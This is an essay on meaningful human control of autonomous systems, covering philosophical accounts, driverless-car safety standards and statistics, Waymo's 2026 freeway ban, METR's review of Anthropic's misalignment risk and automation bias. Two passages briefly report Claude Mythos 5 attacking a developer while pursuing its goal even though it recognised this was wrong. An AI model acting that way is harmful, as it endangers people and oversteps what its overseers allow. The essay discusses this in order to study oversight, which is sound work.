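Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two senses of "reasons". A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

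The difference between motivating and normative reasons could matter a great deal in a car. Suppose the driver wants to take the short route over a bridge because she believes it is open, but it has collapsed. A car that tracks her motivating reasons will drive towards the bridge, whereas a car that tracks normative reasons will turn round.

Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control has to involve normative reasons. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain why people lack control when they act under hypnosis or from an irresistible addiction. Such people still act on beliefs and desires, but they cannot respond to the good reasons they have to act differently.

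This makes it harder to say whose reasons the machine is tracking. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, moral reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If braking would save a pedestrian's life, then the passenger, the engineer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to brake. A car that responds to this reason is tracking the reasons of all three, so we cannot use the tracking condition to determine which of them is responsible.

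Veluwenkamp sees three solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which he prefers.

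Baum and colleagues offer another answer, based on roles. The head of the research group has a special reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a journalist who writes to her does not have that reason. This works well for an agent that acts on behalf of one person, and Baum and colleagues accept that it applies only where someone has such a role. It is less helpful with a driverless car. The engineer, the safety manager and the regulator all have protecting pedestrians as part of their job, so their roles don't single out one of them.

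Veluwenkamp's solution has the odd consequence that, until the residents vote to close their street, the fleet could be under meaningful human control even though no human can control it in the ordinary sense. If tracking means responding correctly to the facts that count for or against an action, a car can meet that condition by itself, and doing so is almost the same as imitating moral control. Tracing adds a person who understands the car and can answer for it, but she doesn't need to be able to change what it does.

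A car that tracked people's actual wishes would avoid this result, but it would also take the driver towards the collapsed bridge. People have good reason to want a car that responds to the facts and also lets someone correct it when it gets the facts wrong.

### The thermostat

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too demanding, because people control many things that cannot track moral reasons. His example is an office thermostat that its owner has set to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could become ill if the room is too cold. This gives the owner a moral reason to turn up the heating. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat, even though it cannot detect this reason.

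A thermostat might seem too simple to count as autonomous, so Wood considers a more advanced one that uses sensors to estimate how warm its owner feels and improves its estimates through machine learning. On the day of the meeting, she is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood adds that she may be able to change the settings only early in the morning. He still thinks she has meaningful human control over the thermostat and has failed in her duty to her colleague, perhaps just because she forgot about him.

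The simple thermostat may not be a counterexample, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to people and machines together. If the owner had remembered her colleague, she would have turned up the heating and the room would have warmed up. The owner and thermostat together can respond to the reason, even though the owner failed to this time.

The thermostat with the morning deadline is a better counterexample. Suppose we change the case slightly, so that the owner has forgotten nothing. Her colleague calls at noon to say he has decided to come after all and will be there in ten minutes. She knows the cold could make him ill and wants to turn up the heating, but she can't. It would be strange to say that she controls the thermostat at noon, although she did control how she set it that morning.

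Wood could reply that the morning decision is enough. He argues that the limits soldiers set before deployment can let them keep meaningful control over weapons they cannot recall. He also says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls her gun, though not exactly where the bullets land, and is using that control with gross negligence. This is a good argument for holding her responsible, but the people underneath need somebody to be able to do something about the bullets. An earlier decision can make a person answerable for what a machine does without giving her the capacity to steer it now.

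### Is control good in itself?

Most people want control over machines because losing it could be dangerous. Nyholm asks whether control can also be good or bad in itself. He treats control as having several parts, which different people may hold. A person has more control over a machine if it acts in line with her values or instructions, if she understands it, and if she can monitor it, intervene in what it does, and change it or switch it off. The engineers of the unsteerable fleet might understand their cars and watch every trip, and the cars might do what nearly everyone wants, but the engineers cannot intervene or make changes.

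Nyholm thinks that whether control is good in itself depends on who is controlling what. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself. Kant, for instance, considered it part of a person's inner worth, but only when combined with a good will. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

Nyholm applies both ideas to AI. Some AI systems can be extensions of the people or organisations that use them, in which case keeping control of the system is a kind of self-control. A military unit that keeps control of its AI weapons shows self-control as a group. Someone who loses control of an AI system she is using is a little like someone who drinks too much and then loses control of her car.

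Nyholm doubts that robots will ever really be persons, but he thinks a robot that looks and acts like a person can symbolise one, and that complete control over it would then symbolise something deeply wrong. Losing control of the robot might be unsafe, so its makers face a dilemma. He suggests that they avoid giving robots a human form unless there is a very strong reason for it.

One reply is that nobody wants complete control over a robot or a person. Even a very controlling manager doesn't care how often his staff blink. People want considerable control, which is not always wrong, even over another person. A teacher may stop a pupil from cheating, and the head of a research project may insist that her team do the work they were hired for. Such roles also limit control, so an employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with his religion. Controlling a humanlike robot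 might be more like managing an employee than owning a slave.

The comparison is imperfect because an employee has usually agreed to the job and can resign. But if the robot is not a person, nobody's consent is missing. Nyholm's worry is then only about what the relationship symbolises, and it is not clear why it should symbolise slavery rather than employment.

A driverless car doesn't look like a person, so only the argument about self-control applies to it. That argument works less well for passengers, since having someone else drive doesn't mean a taxi passenger lacks self-control. It works better for the company that runs the cars, because the cars pursue the company's goals. It doesn't explain why the residents should be able to close their street, since the cars are not an extension of the residents.

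Nyholm also mentions the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose view fits the residents' case better. She counts control over one's environment, including the right to take part in politics, as part of a good and dignified life. If the residents vote to close their street and nothing happens, they have lost some of this control, even if the cars drive well.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. As Mills describes the argument, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide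 becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar point earlier that month. He said that having to lose all agency and control over the future in return for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

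Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post, in which he distinguishes governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He considers it a terrible idea to let AI govern. People have long defended autocracy by saying it leads to better or faster decisions. He thinks that even if this were true, of autocracy or of AI, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency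 or security.

His view of automating tasks is more mixed. He expects automation to save many lives, but he thinks society may want to limit it in some areas, such as where AI builds the next generation of AI or puts many people out of work. He adds that people will sometimes prefer to do something themselves even if AI could do it better.

Amodei's distinction helps to show why the comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than its supporters want. People who use self-driving cars hand over the near decisions but keep the distant ones. Passengers still choose where to go, and the public can still lower the speed limit or close a street. If people let AI govern, they would hand over the distant decisions too, and accident statistics are no evidence that this would be wise.

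However, the line between tasks and government is hard to draw. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the AI industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two questions apart. The research leader never asked her email agent to set a policy on students, but hundreds of small tasks added up to a policy. Similarly, cars that choose their own routes determine which streets get the traffic, which councils normally decide.

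Anthropic faces a version of this problem with its AI model, Claude. Amodei wrote that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times points out that he did not say where the limit should be, and that by Anthropic's account Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Whether people can still understand and change the result may be a better test than the size of the task.

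Amodei's principle that people should never trade self-determination for security is also very strict. Suppose a city could choose between the unsteerable fleet and a steerable one that kills more people. Many residents might accept a very small extra risk to keep the power to close their own streets, but few would accept thousands of extra deaths. Amodei could say that the principle doesn't apply because traffic is a task, but closing a street is also a matter of government. It seems more plausible that the capacity to steer has some value beyond safety, and that a large enough gain in safety can outweigh that value.

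People might also decide democratically to give up control. A city that votes to hand its traffic to the unsteerable fleet is exercising self-determination. But neither next year's voters nor the children who grow up there will be able to reverse the decision.

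## How much control is enough under uncertainty

A city choosing between two fleets of cars would need to know how many people each will kill, and nobody can know that in advance. Ordinary driving is uncertain too. A careful driver looks both ways before pulling out of a junction, but a parked lorry might still hide a motorcycle. If control required certainty, she would have no control over her car.

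Miracchi (2021), in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, concludes that meaningful human control over weapons cannot require complete information, infallibility or the power to call off an attack at every moment. She borrows an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who write about autonomous weapons. A fighter pilot fires at a target too far away to see, relying on sensors to find it and on computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot still has meaningful human control.

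In Miracchi's view, control requires people to keep their uncertainty within permissible limits. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack any tank it finds in a valley. The commander knows the description of the targets but not which tanks the weapon will hit. Miracchi asks whether this ignorance is permissible, and she expects societies to disagree. She also asks how likely an unforeseen event between launch and impact must be before somebody needs to be able to intervene.

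These are good questions to ask about a weapon, but they don't show how much uncertainty is too much. To answer that, we need a way to measure control.

### Control as a success rate

In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) describes a hopeless baseball player called Frankie who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie did exactly what he intended but had almost no control over it. If the ball had come in slightly higher or faster, he would probably have missed.

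Shepherd therefore measures control by repetition. An agent's degree of control over a goal is the rate at which it would achieve that goal across a large, well-chosen set of circumstances, provided its plan to achieve the goal helps cause what it does each time. In one of his examples, Bill aims for the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control over those goals are 0.46 and 0.82.

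The result also depends on the circumstances. An amateur darts player may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well anywhere. Shepherd distinguishes "cold" control from "hot" control, which an agent has when another motive, such as fear, conflicts with its intention. A machine feels no fear, but its task might have a similar effect. When asked, Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised that attacking a real developer was wrong, but it attacked anyway while pursuing its goal.

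Shepherd's definition of control counts success by the agent's own goal, so a drone whose goal is to poison wells has excellent control if it does so reliably. To measure a control gap, we should instead count how often the machine does what moral reasons require. If a car stops for 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians it could avoid, its degree of control over those situations is 0.999. We should calculate separate rates for other failures, because stopping slightly past a white line is much less serious than hitting someone.

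This also helps with the odd comparison between causal and moral control in the definition of a control gap, because both become rates. Causal control is how often the car does what the reasons require, and moral control is how often it ought to.

### Who chooses the circumstances

A car's success rate can be almost anything, depending on the circumstances in which people measure it. Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) sets two requirements for choosing those circumstances. The set must be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the rate, and whoever chooses it must state what stays fixed and what varies. Beyond that, Shepherd thinks the right choice depends on what one wants to find out.

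This is reasonable advice for a philosopher, but a car company has an interest in the answer. It could truthfully report the success rate on dry suburban streets at noon, while a road worker would rather know how the car behaves around traffic cones at night. Since the worker bears the risk and the company makes the money, the company shouldn't have the final say. But it has to be involved, because its engineers know the most about the car's weaknesses.

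Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister makes the final decision on whether a car can drive itself safely in particular locations and circumstances. The car's authorisation must list those locations and circumstances, so a car could be authorised for motorways but not for city centres.

Shepherd also warns against combining an agent's success rates across every set of circumstances into a single number. An agent might succeed 80% of the time in one set, 70% in another and 26% in a third. An average would hide the reason for the poor result, so he compares an agent's control to a multidimensional histogram. A regulator still has to decide yes or no, which requires a threshold.

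### Four possible standards

The lowest plausible threshold is the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and they make it much worse. Suppose such people drive 5% of all miles and are ten times as dangerous as everyone else. The average driver is then 1.45 times as dangerous as an unimpaired one. A car that is 20% safer than average would still be 16% more dangerous than an unimpaired driver.

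Most regulators have chosen a higher standard, a careful and competent driver. The British Act requires safety principles that aim to make roads safer overall and to make self-driving cars' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, when the government published draft principles that set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final version should go to Parliament in 2027. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises similar United Nations rules as requiring cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

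It is hard to say exactly how safe such a driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would let manufacturers explain how they apply the UN standard, without presuming any method to be better than another. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which the driver would be good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

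*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the British draft, rejects a numerical target because small early fleets would not produce enough data to test whether they met it, and because collision rates vary between kinds of road. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department believes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars collectively will be as safe as such drivers.

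Passing a driving test is weaker evidence that a machine can handle untested situations than that a person can. A person who drives well for 40 minutes with an examiner can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian carrying a mirror, because she has been recognising people all her life. An autonomous car might pass the same test and fail to recognise that pedestrian.

British safety law often uses a different standard, under which a company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, this has meant that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This explains why a company with an excellent record is still at fault for ignoring a junction that it could fix cheaply. But a dangerous car that would be ruinously expensive to improve may already meet this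 standard, and it still shouldn't be on the road. The rule therefore also needs a ceiling on risk, which the standard of the careful and competent driver could provide.

A fourth possibility, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow for, is to hold machines to a stricter standard than any human. A good reason to do so is that a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars on the same day, whereas one driver's bad habit endangers only the people near her.

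The main argument against a stricter standard is that it delays cars that would already save lives. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year, careful and competent cars would kill 700, and even better cars would kill 400 but need five more years of work. Waiting five years for the better cars would mean 1,500 more deaths than releasing the first ones now. Waiting could still be worthwhile if releasing the first cars meant that nobody ever built the better ones. Otherwise, the country should allow the first cars and tighten the standard as engineers learn how to meet it. The requirement to take every reasonably practicable precaution tightens automatically as precautions get cheaper.

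### One choice or 100,000

All four standards leave open whether to judge a machine by its individual choices or by the total effect of its design. Thoma shows in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that these two ways of judging can conflict.

In her example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes.

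A machine that minimises expected deaths will change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in their lane, even after careful thought, to rule out killing two people. She calls this caution risk aversion and sees nothing obviously irrational or immoral about it. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, without valuing some lives less than others.

Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for 100,000 such situations. If the cars always stay in their lane, they will kill about 300 people. If they always change lanes, they will kill about 200, and Thoma calculates that the chance of more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7%. The chance that changing lanes kills more people in total than staying is about one in 10,000. The caution that seemed reasonable for one car almost certainly leads to about 100 more deaths when it is the rule for all of them.

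Which rule is right depends on whom the car acts for, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. If the car stands in for its user, it should perhaps share her attitude to risk, and might even let her set it. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a user may feel responsible for what her car does. If the car stands in for the designer or regulator, it should minimise expected deaths. That option gives companies and governments power over decisions that individual drivers used to make, and the cars will sometimes do things that a thoughtful driver would reject. Thoma sees serious drawbacks to both options.

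The designer's view seems more appropriate for pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the user's attitude to risk and have good reason to prefer the rule that kills fewer people. But this creates a problem for using the careful and competent driver as a standard. If careful drivers would stay in their lane, a car that changes lanes does not meet that standard, and examiners who look only at behaviour might mark it down even though the rule it follows saves 100 lives.

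Thoma's result also assumes, as she says, that the machine knows the probabilities and that what happens in one situation doesn't affect what happens in another. Over many lane changes, bad luck evens out, but the harm from a shared error adds up. If all the cars had a fault that made them underestimate the speed of traffic behind them, and the real chance of a crash when changing lanes were 0.2%, always changing lanes would kill about 400 people instead of 200.

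### How many miles it takes

Regulators can make such a mistake less likely by checking a car's record, but showing that an event is rare requires a great many miles of driving.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To show with confidence *c* that the true rate is below *r*, this probability must be no greater than 1 − *c*, since otherwise a car with a rate of *r* could too easily have had a clean record by luck. Solving for *n* gives

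*n* = −ln(1 − *c*) / *r*.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r* deaths per mile, a self-driving car must drive −ln(0.05)/*r* miles, or about 3/*r*, without a death. If *r* is one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate on American roads, the car needs about 300 million miles.

One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million. A good car can also easily fail the test. If its real death rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of driving the first 300 million miles without a death.

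Waymo has one of the few records long enough to compare with these figures. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if nobody had died over those miles, 270 million would give only 93% confidence that the death rate was below one per 100 million.

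The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are much more common. If human drivers had, for illustration, three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 810 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 146. Chance might plausibly move that number between about 123 and 172, so the real reduction would be between 79% and 85%, which is too large for luck to explain.

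It also leaves a wide margin for the higher standard of a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport points out that Waymo's earlier figures, from 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, suggest its cars outperform an average driver. A careful and competent driver is safer than average, but would have to crash less than 18% as often as the comparison drivers to beat an 82% reduction.

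However, the rate of injury crashes is an imperfect guide to the rate of deaths, because a car might avoid nearly every low-speed collision and still, very rarely, cause a fatal crash at high speed.

Software updates weaken all of this evidence. The 270 million miles were driven with many versions of Waymo's software, and none with the next version. If a company's current version had driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone could rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a bound far too weak to be useful.

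Some of the older evidence should still count, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Engineers can also replay recorded situations to check that a new version handles them at least as well. But replays can't include situations that no car has yet met, and an update that fixes one problem may cause another. According to Bennett Jones, the UN rules don't let a car rely on software that modifies itself by learning as it drives. With such software, there might be no fixed version to test.

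### How an average can hide a control gap

A car can have an excellent overall record and still be very dangerous in some conditions. For example, a car might fail once per million miles on ordinary roads but 200 times per million miles in road closures, which make up 0.1% of its driving. A human driver might fail twice per million miles everywhere. Over 100 million miles, the two would compare as follows.

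| | Miles | Car's failures | Human's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9 million | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| Road closures | 0.1 million | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 million | 119.9 | 200 |

The car is about 40% safer than the average human overall but 100 times worse in closures, which account for a thousandth of its miles and a sixth of its failures. If the average human is the standard and we look only at the total, the car passes easily.

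The car still has a control gap. A person with enough moral control would slow down when she saw cones and workers, and the car does far worse in this situation, which it will certainly meet. The car is safer on average because it reduces the risk to most road users, but it puts the people who work in closures in much more danger. This would count against the car under the British draft principles, which say that manufacturers should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

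Finding the gap takes fewer miles than showing that there isn't one. After 10 million miles, the car will have driven about 10,000 miles in closures and failed there about twice. A human driver would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of failing twice in that distance, so anyone who looked at closures separately would be suspicious. But a car would have to drive about 1.5 million miles in closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe there as a human. Since closures make up 0.1% of its driving, that would take 1.5 billion miles in total. Companies have to test closures deliberately instead of waiting for the cars to come across them.

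Something like this happened in California in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on 11 November. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working.

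Waymo's average safety record was good, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. This is consistent with the DMV's freeway ban, because the DMV was looking at only a small part of the driving that the average covers.

Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. When it paused its freeway rides over the same problem in May, it said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A few errors are a tiny share of that number, but a construction zone may be just a few cones on a city street, and the errors that worried the DMV happened in closed sections of freeway. The more relevant figure is how often the cars met a closed freeway and drove in.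 Shepherd's problem of choosing the circumstances arises here, and a company's licence depends on the answer.

An update is also weak evidence that a problem has gone away. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that freeway rides resumed after the May pause, starting in Phoenix. The November incidents happened despite the corrections.

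The incidents suggest a control gap, since a careful driver would not keep entering closed roads. They don't show that Waymo's cars handle closures worse than people do, because human drivers also ignore cones and these reports don't compare the two. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, as it should if a control gap matters even before it causes harm.

However, barring the car from all freeways can increase failures. In the imaginary example, keeping the car out of closures alone would reduce failures from about 120 to 100 per 100 million miles, even if human drivers took over those miles. Keeping it off every road that might have a closure would raise them to 200, because people would drive instead. So a broad bar makes sense mainly when nobody can reliably keep the car away from closures, or when the workers' claim to protection outweighs a larger benefit to everyone else. A temporary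 bar does less harm and gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem. California's order lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the road-closure example, somebody knew the failure rates, but often nobody does. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers cannot write a complete description of a city street, because it contains too much and keeps changing. Engineers also can't rely on the machine's own estimates. The paper describes software that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. If the car uses such numbers in Thoma's calculation, it may choose the wrong lane with high confidence.

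Suppose a company wants to send its cars through a new kind of junction. Its engineers think the chance of a dangerous failure on each trip is between one in a million and one in a thousand. With 100,000 trips a year, this means anything from one failure in ten years to 100 a year. The engineers have no reason to think the midpoint is more accurate than any other number in the range.

They could instead assume the worst and stay away. Thoma mentions that some philosophers defend precautionary principles of this kind. But applied to everything, such a principle would forbid nearly all driving, since something terrible could happen on almost any street.

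A better approach is to learn from a trial that limits the harm from failures. The company could send the cars through the junction about 3,000 times with a trained driver ready to brake. If she never has to intervene, the mileage formula, applied to trips, gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. After 30,000 trips without an intervention, the limit falls to one in 10,000. The company can then decide whether to remove the driver, but it still needs to watch for changes such as new street lamps.

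A trial with a human driver works because the driver can prevent most of the harm while the company is learning. People's capacity to steer a machine therefore matters more when they know less about how well it controls itself. Such trials work badly if a single failure could be catastrophic or if the machine behaves differently when it detects a test. In those cases, a trial without failures proves much less, and the case for assuming the worst is stronger.

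### Low risk without control

Advanced AI models raise both of these difficulties. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, their pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but its confidence rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or the training meant to align the models.

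METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, the models are like the toy robot that bumps into people's ankles, which is acceptable only because the robot is so light. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account, the models would then have no control gap for catastrophic harm. They could still have control gaps for lesser harms, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it tried to attack a stranger.

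Relying on a system's weakness for safety is reasonable if the weakness will last. A shuttle that can't exceed walking pace doesn't need to judge distances as well as a racing driver. But AI companies are working to make their models more capable, which removes the weakness that keeps the risk low. A low risk estimate for July's models is weak evidence about the next ones, much as a car's record is weak evidence about software that hasn't driven yet. The evidence is weaker still for AI models, because a car's next version will probably be similar to the last, while the next model is meant to be more capable.

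Low risk may therefore be enough to justify using a model today, provided its evaluators judged its capabilities correctly. But its enablers may still have more to do to meet the duty of moral control. They know that the next model may be strong enough to do serious harm, so they need better evidence of how it will use that strength before they release it. The current model's harmless record isn't enough, just as a toddler who has never hurt anyone with a plastic hammer shouldn't therefore be given a real one.

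## How people lose the capacity to steer a machine

The capacity to steer a machine is the ability to change what it does, in time and for good reasons. People can lose this capacity even while every control still works. For example, a company that tests a self-driving car at a new junction relies on the trained driver on board to brake in time, and she needs more than a working pedal to do that.

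### Too little time to act

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film, then signal her to take over when the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. She has to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out before the automation reaches its limit. Engineers call the time she has to do this the time budget.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 articles on these handovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Putting hands back on the wheel doesn't count, because it's closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in very different situations.

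In one of the review's analyses, covering 520 takeover cases, drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in that time. But the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, for example, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

A minority of drivers are also much slower than the rest in the same situation. In another experiment, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. A car designed around the average driver would give some people too little time.

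A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly. In one study, drivers took over after 2.07 seconds on average when they had three seconds to do so, and after 3.47 seconds when they had 11. People evidently hurry when they have to, so measured takeover times partly reflect the deadline rather than the time a driver needs. Liang and colleagues report that hurried drivers tend to overreact. Researchers often allow seven seconds, but some have found that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation by then, and recommended times range from five to 15 seconds. More time helps only up to a point, because a driver who gets the request too early may mistake it for a false alarm.

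Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers. The average may be low because those drivers were already watching the road.

All these times are measured from the car's request for someone to take over, so they apply only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes the reflection in a pedestrian's mirror for open road won't make that request.

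A driverless car has no driver who can take over. The people who can steer it are the engineers who can change its software and the officials who can restrict where it drives, and both groups need days or weeks to act. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways six days after three of them entered a closed one. That is fast for a regulator, but it would have been too slow to protect a worker in the cars' path.

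### Behaviour that people cannot predict or understand

To intervene for good reasons, a person has to know roughly what the machine will do if she leaves it alone, but she doesn't need to know how it works inside. A rider, for example, can know that her horse shies at plastic bags without being able to explain what goes on in its brain.

Machines that learn can make this kind of knowledge unreliable, because a machine may have learned a rule that fits everything people have seen it do but fails in a new situation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and anyone watching would have felt sure that the agent was trying to reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

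Explanations can make people rely on an AI system too much, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. If software flags an invoice as a duplicate and shows the clerk both copies, she can check in seconds. If it labels a shadow on an X-ray harmless and adds a fluent paragraph of reasons, the radiologist still has to study the X-ray, but the paragraph may make her feel she doesn't need to. The paper also cites a finding that people who had fluent AI help with office work felt they understood a great deal when they had learned very little.

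### Fading attention

A supervisor also has to notice when something is wrong. This is harder with a reliable machine, since she can watch it for hours without needing to intervene. Baum and colleagues point out that monitoring is the part of supervision people do worst over long periods, partly because odd behaviour starts to look normal. Long passive monitoring can also tire a driver without making her sleepy, so a check for drooping eyelids might miss her fatigue.

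Psychologists call it "automation bias" when people rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. This leads to errors of commission, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose because the software recommended it, and errors of omission, as when she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alarm.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. On this view, the nurse may over-rely on the software because she has six other patients and it is usually right, rather than because she is lazy.

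People who notice a machine's error may still not correct it if doing so is a nuisance. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

People don't always follow a machine's advice. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. People can also lose control through distrust, for instance when a driver ignores a justified warning. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how much people miss when a machine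 gives no alert.

The results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four negative studies used experts doing tasks like their own. Many of the positive ones used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's answers. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. But short studies may also understate it, because the experts in them haven't spent two years using a system that gets nearly everything right.

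The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens over-reliance on automation. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), some studies found that people rely on automation more when they are short of time, and others found that they rely on it less. Deference can also fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits.

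The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. This awareness may help a little, but it doesn't remove the tendency.

### Skills lost through disuse

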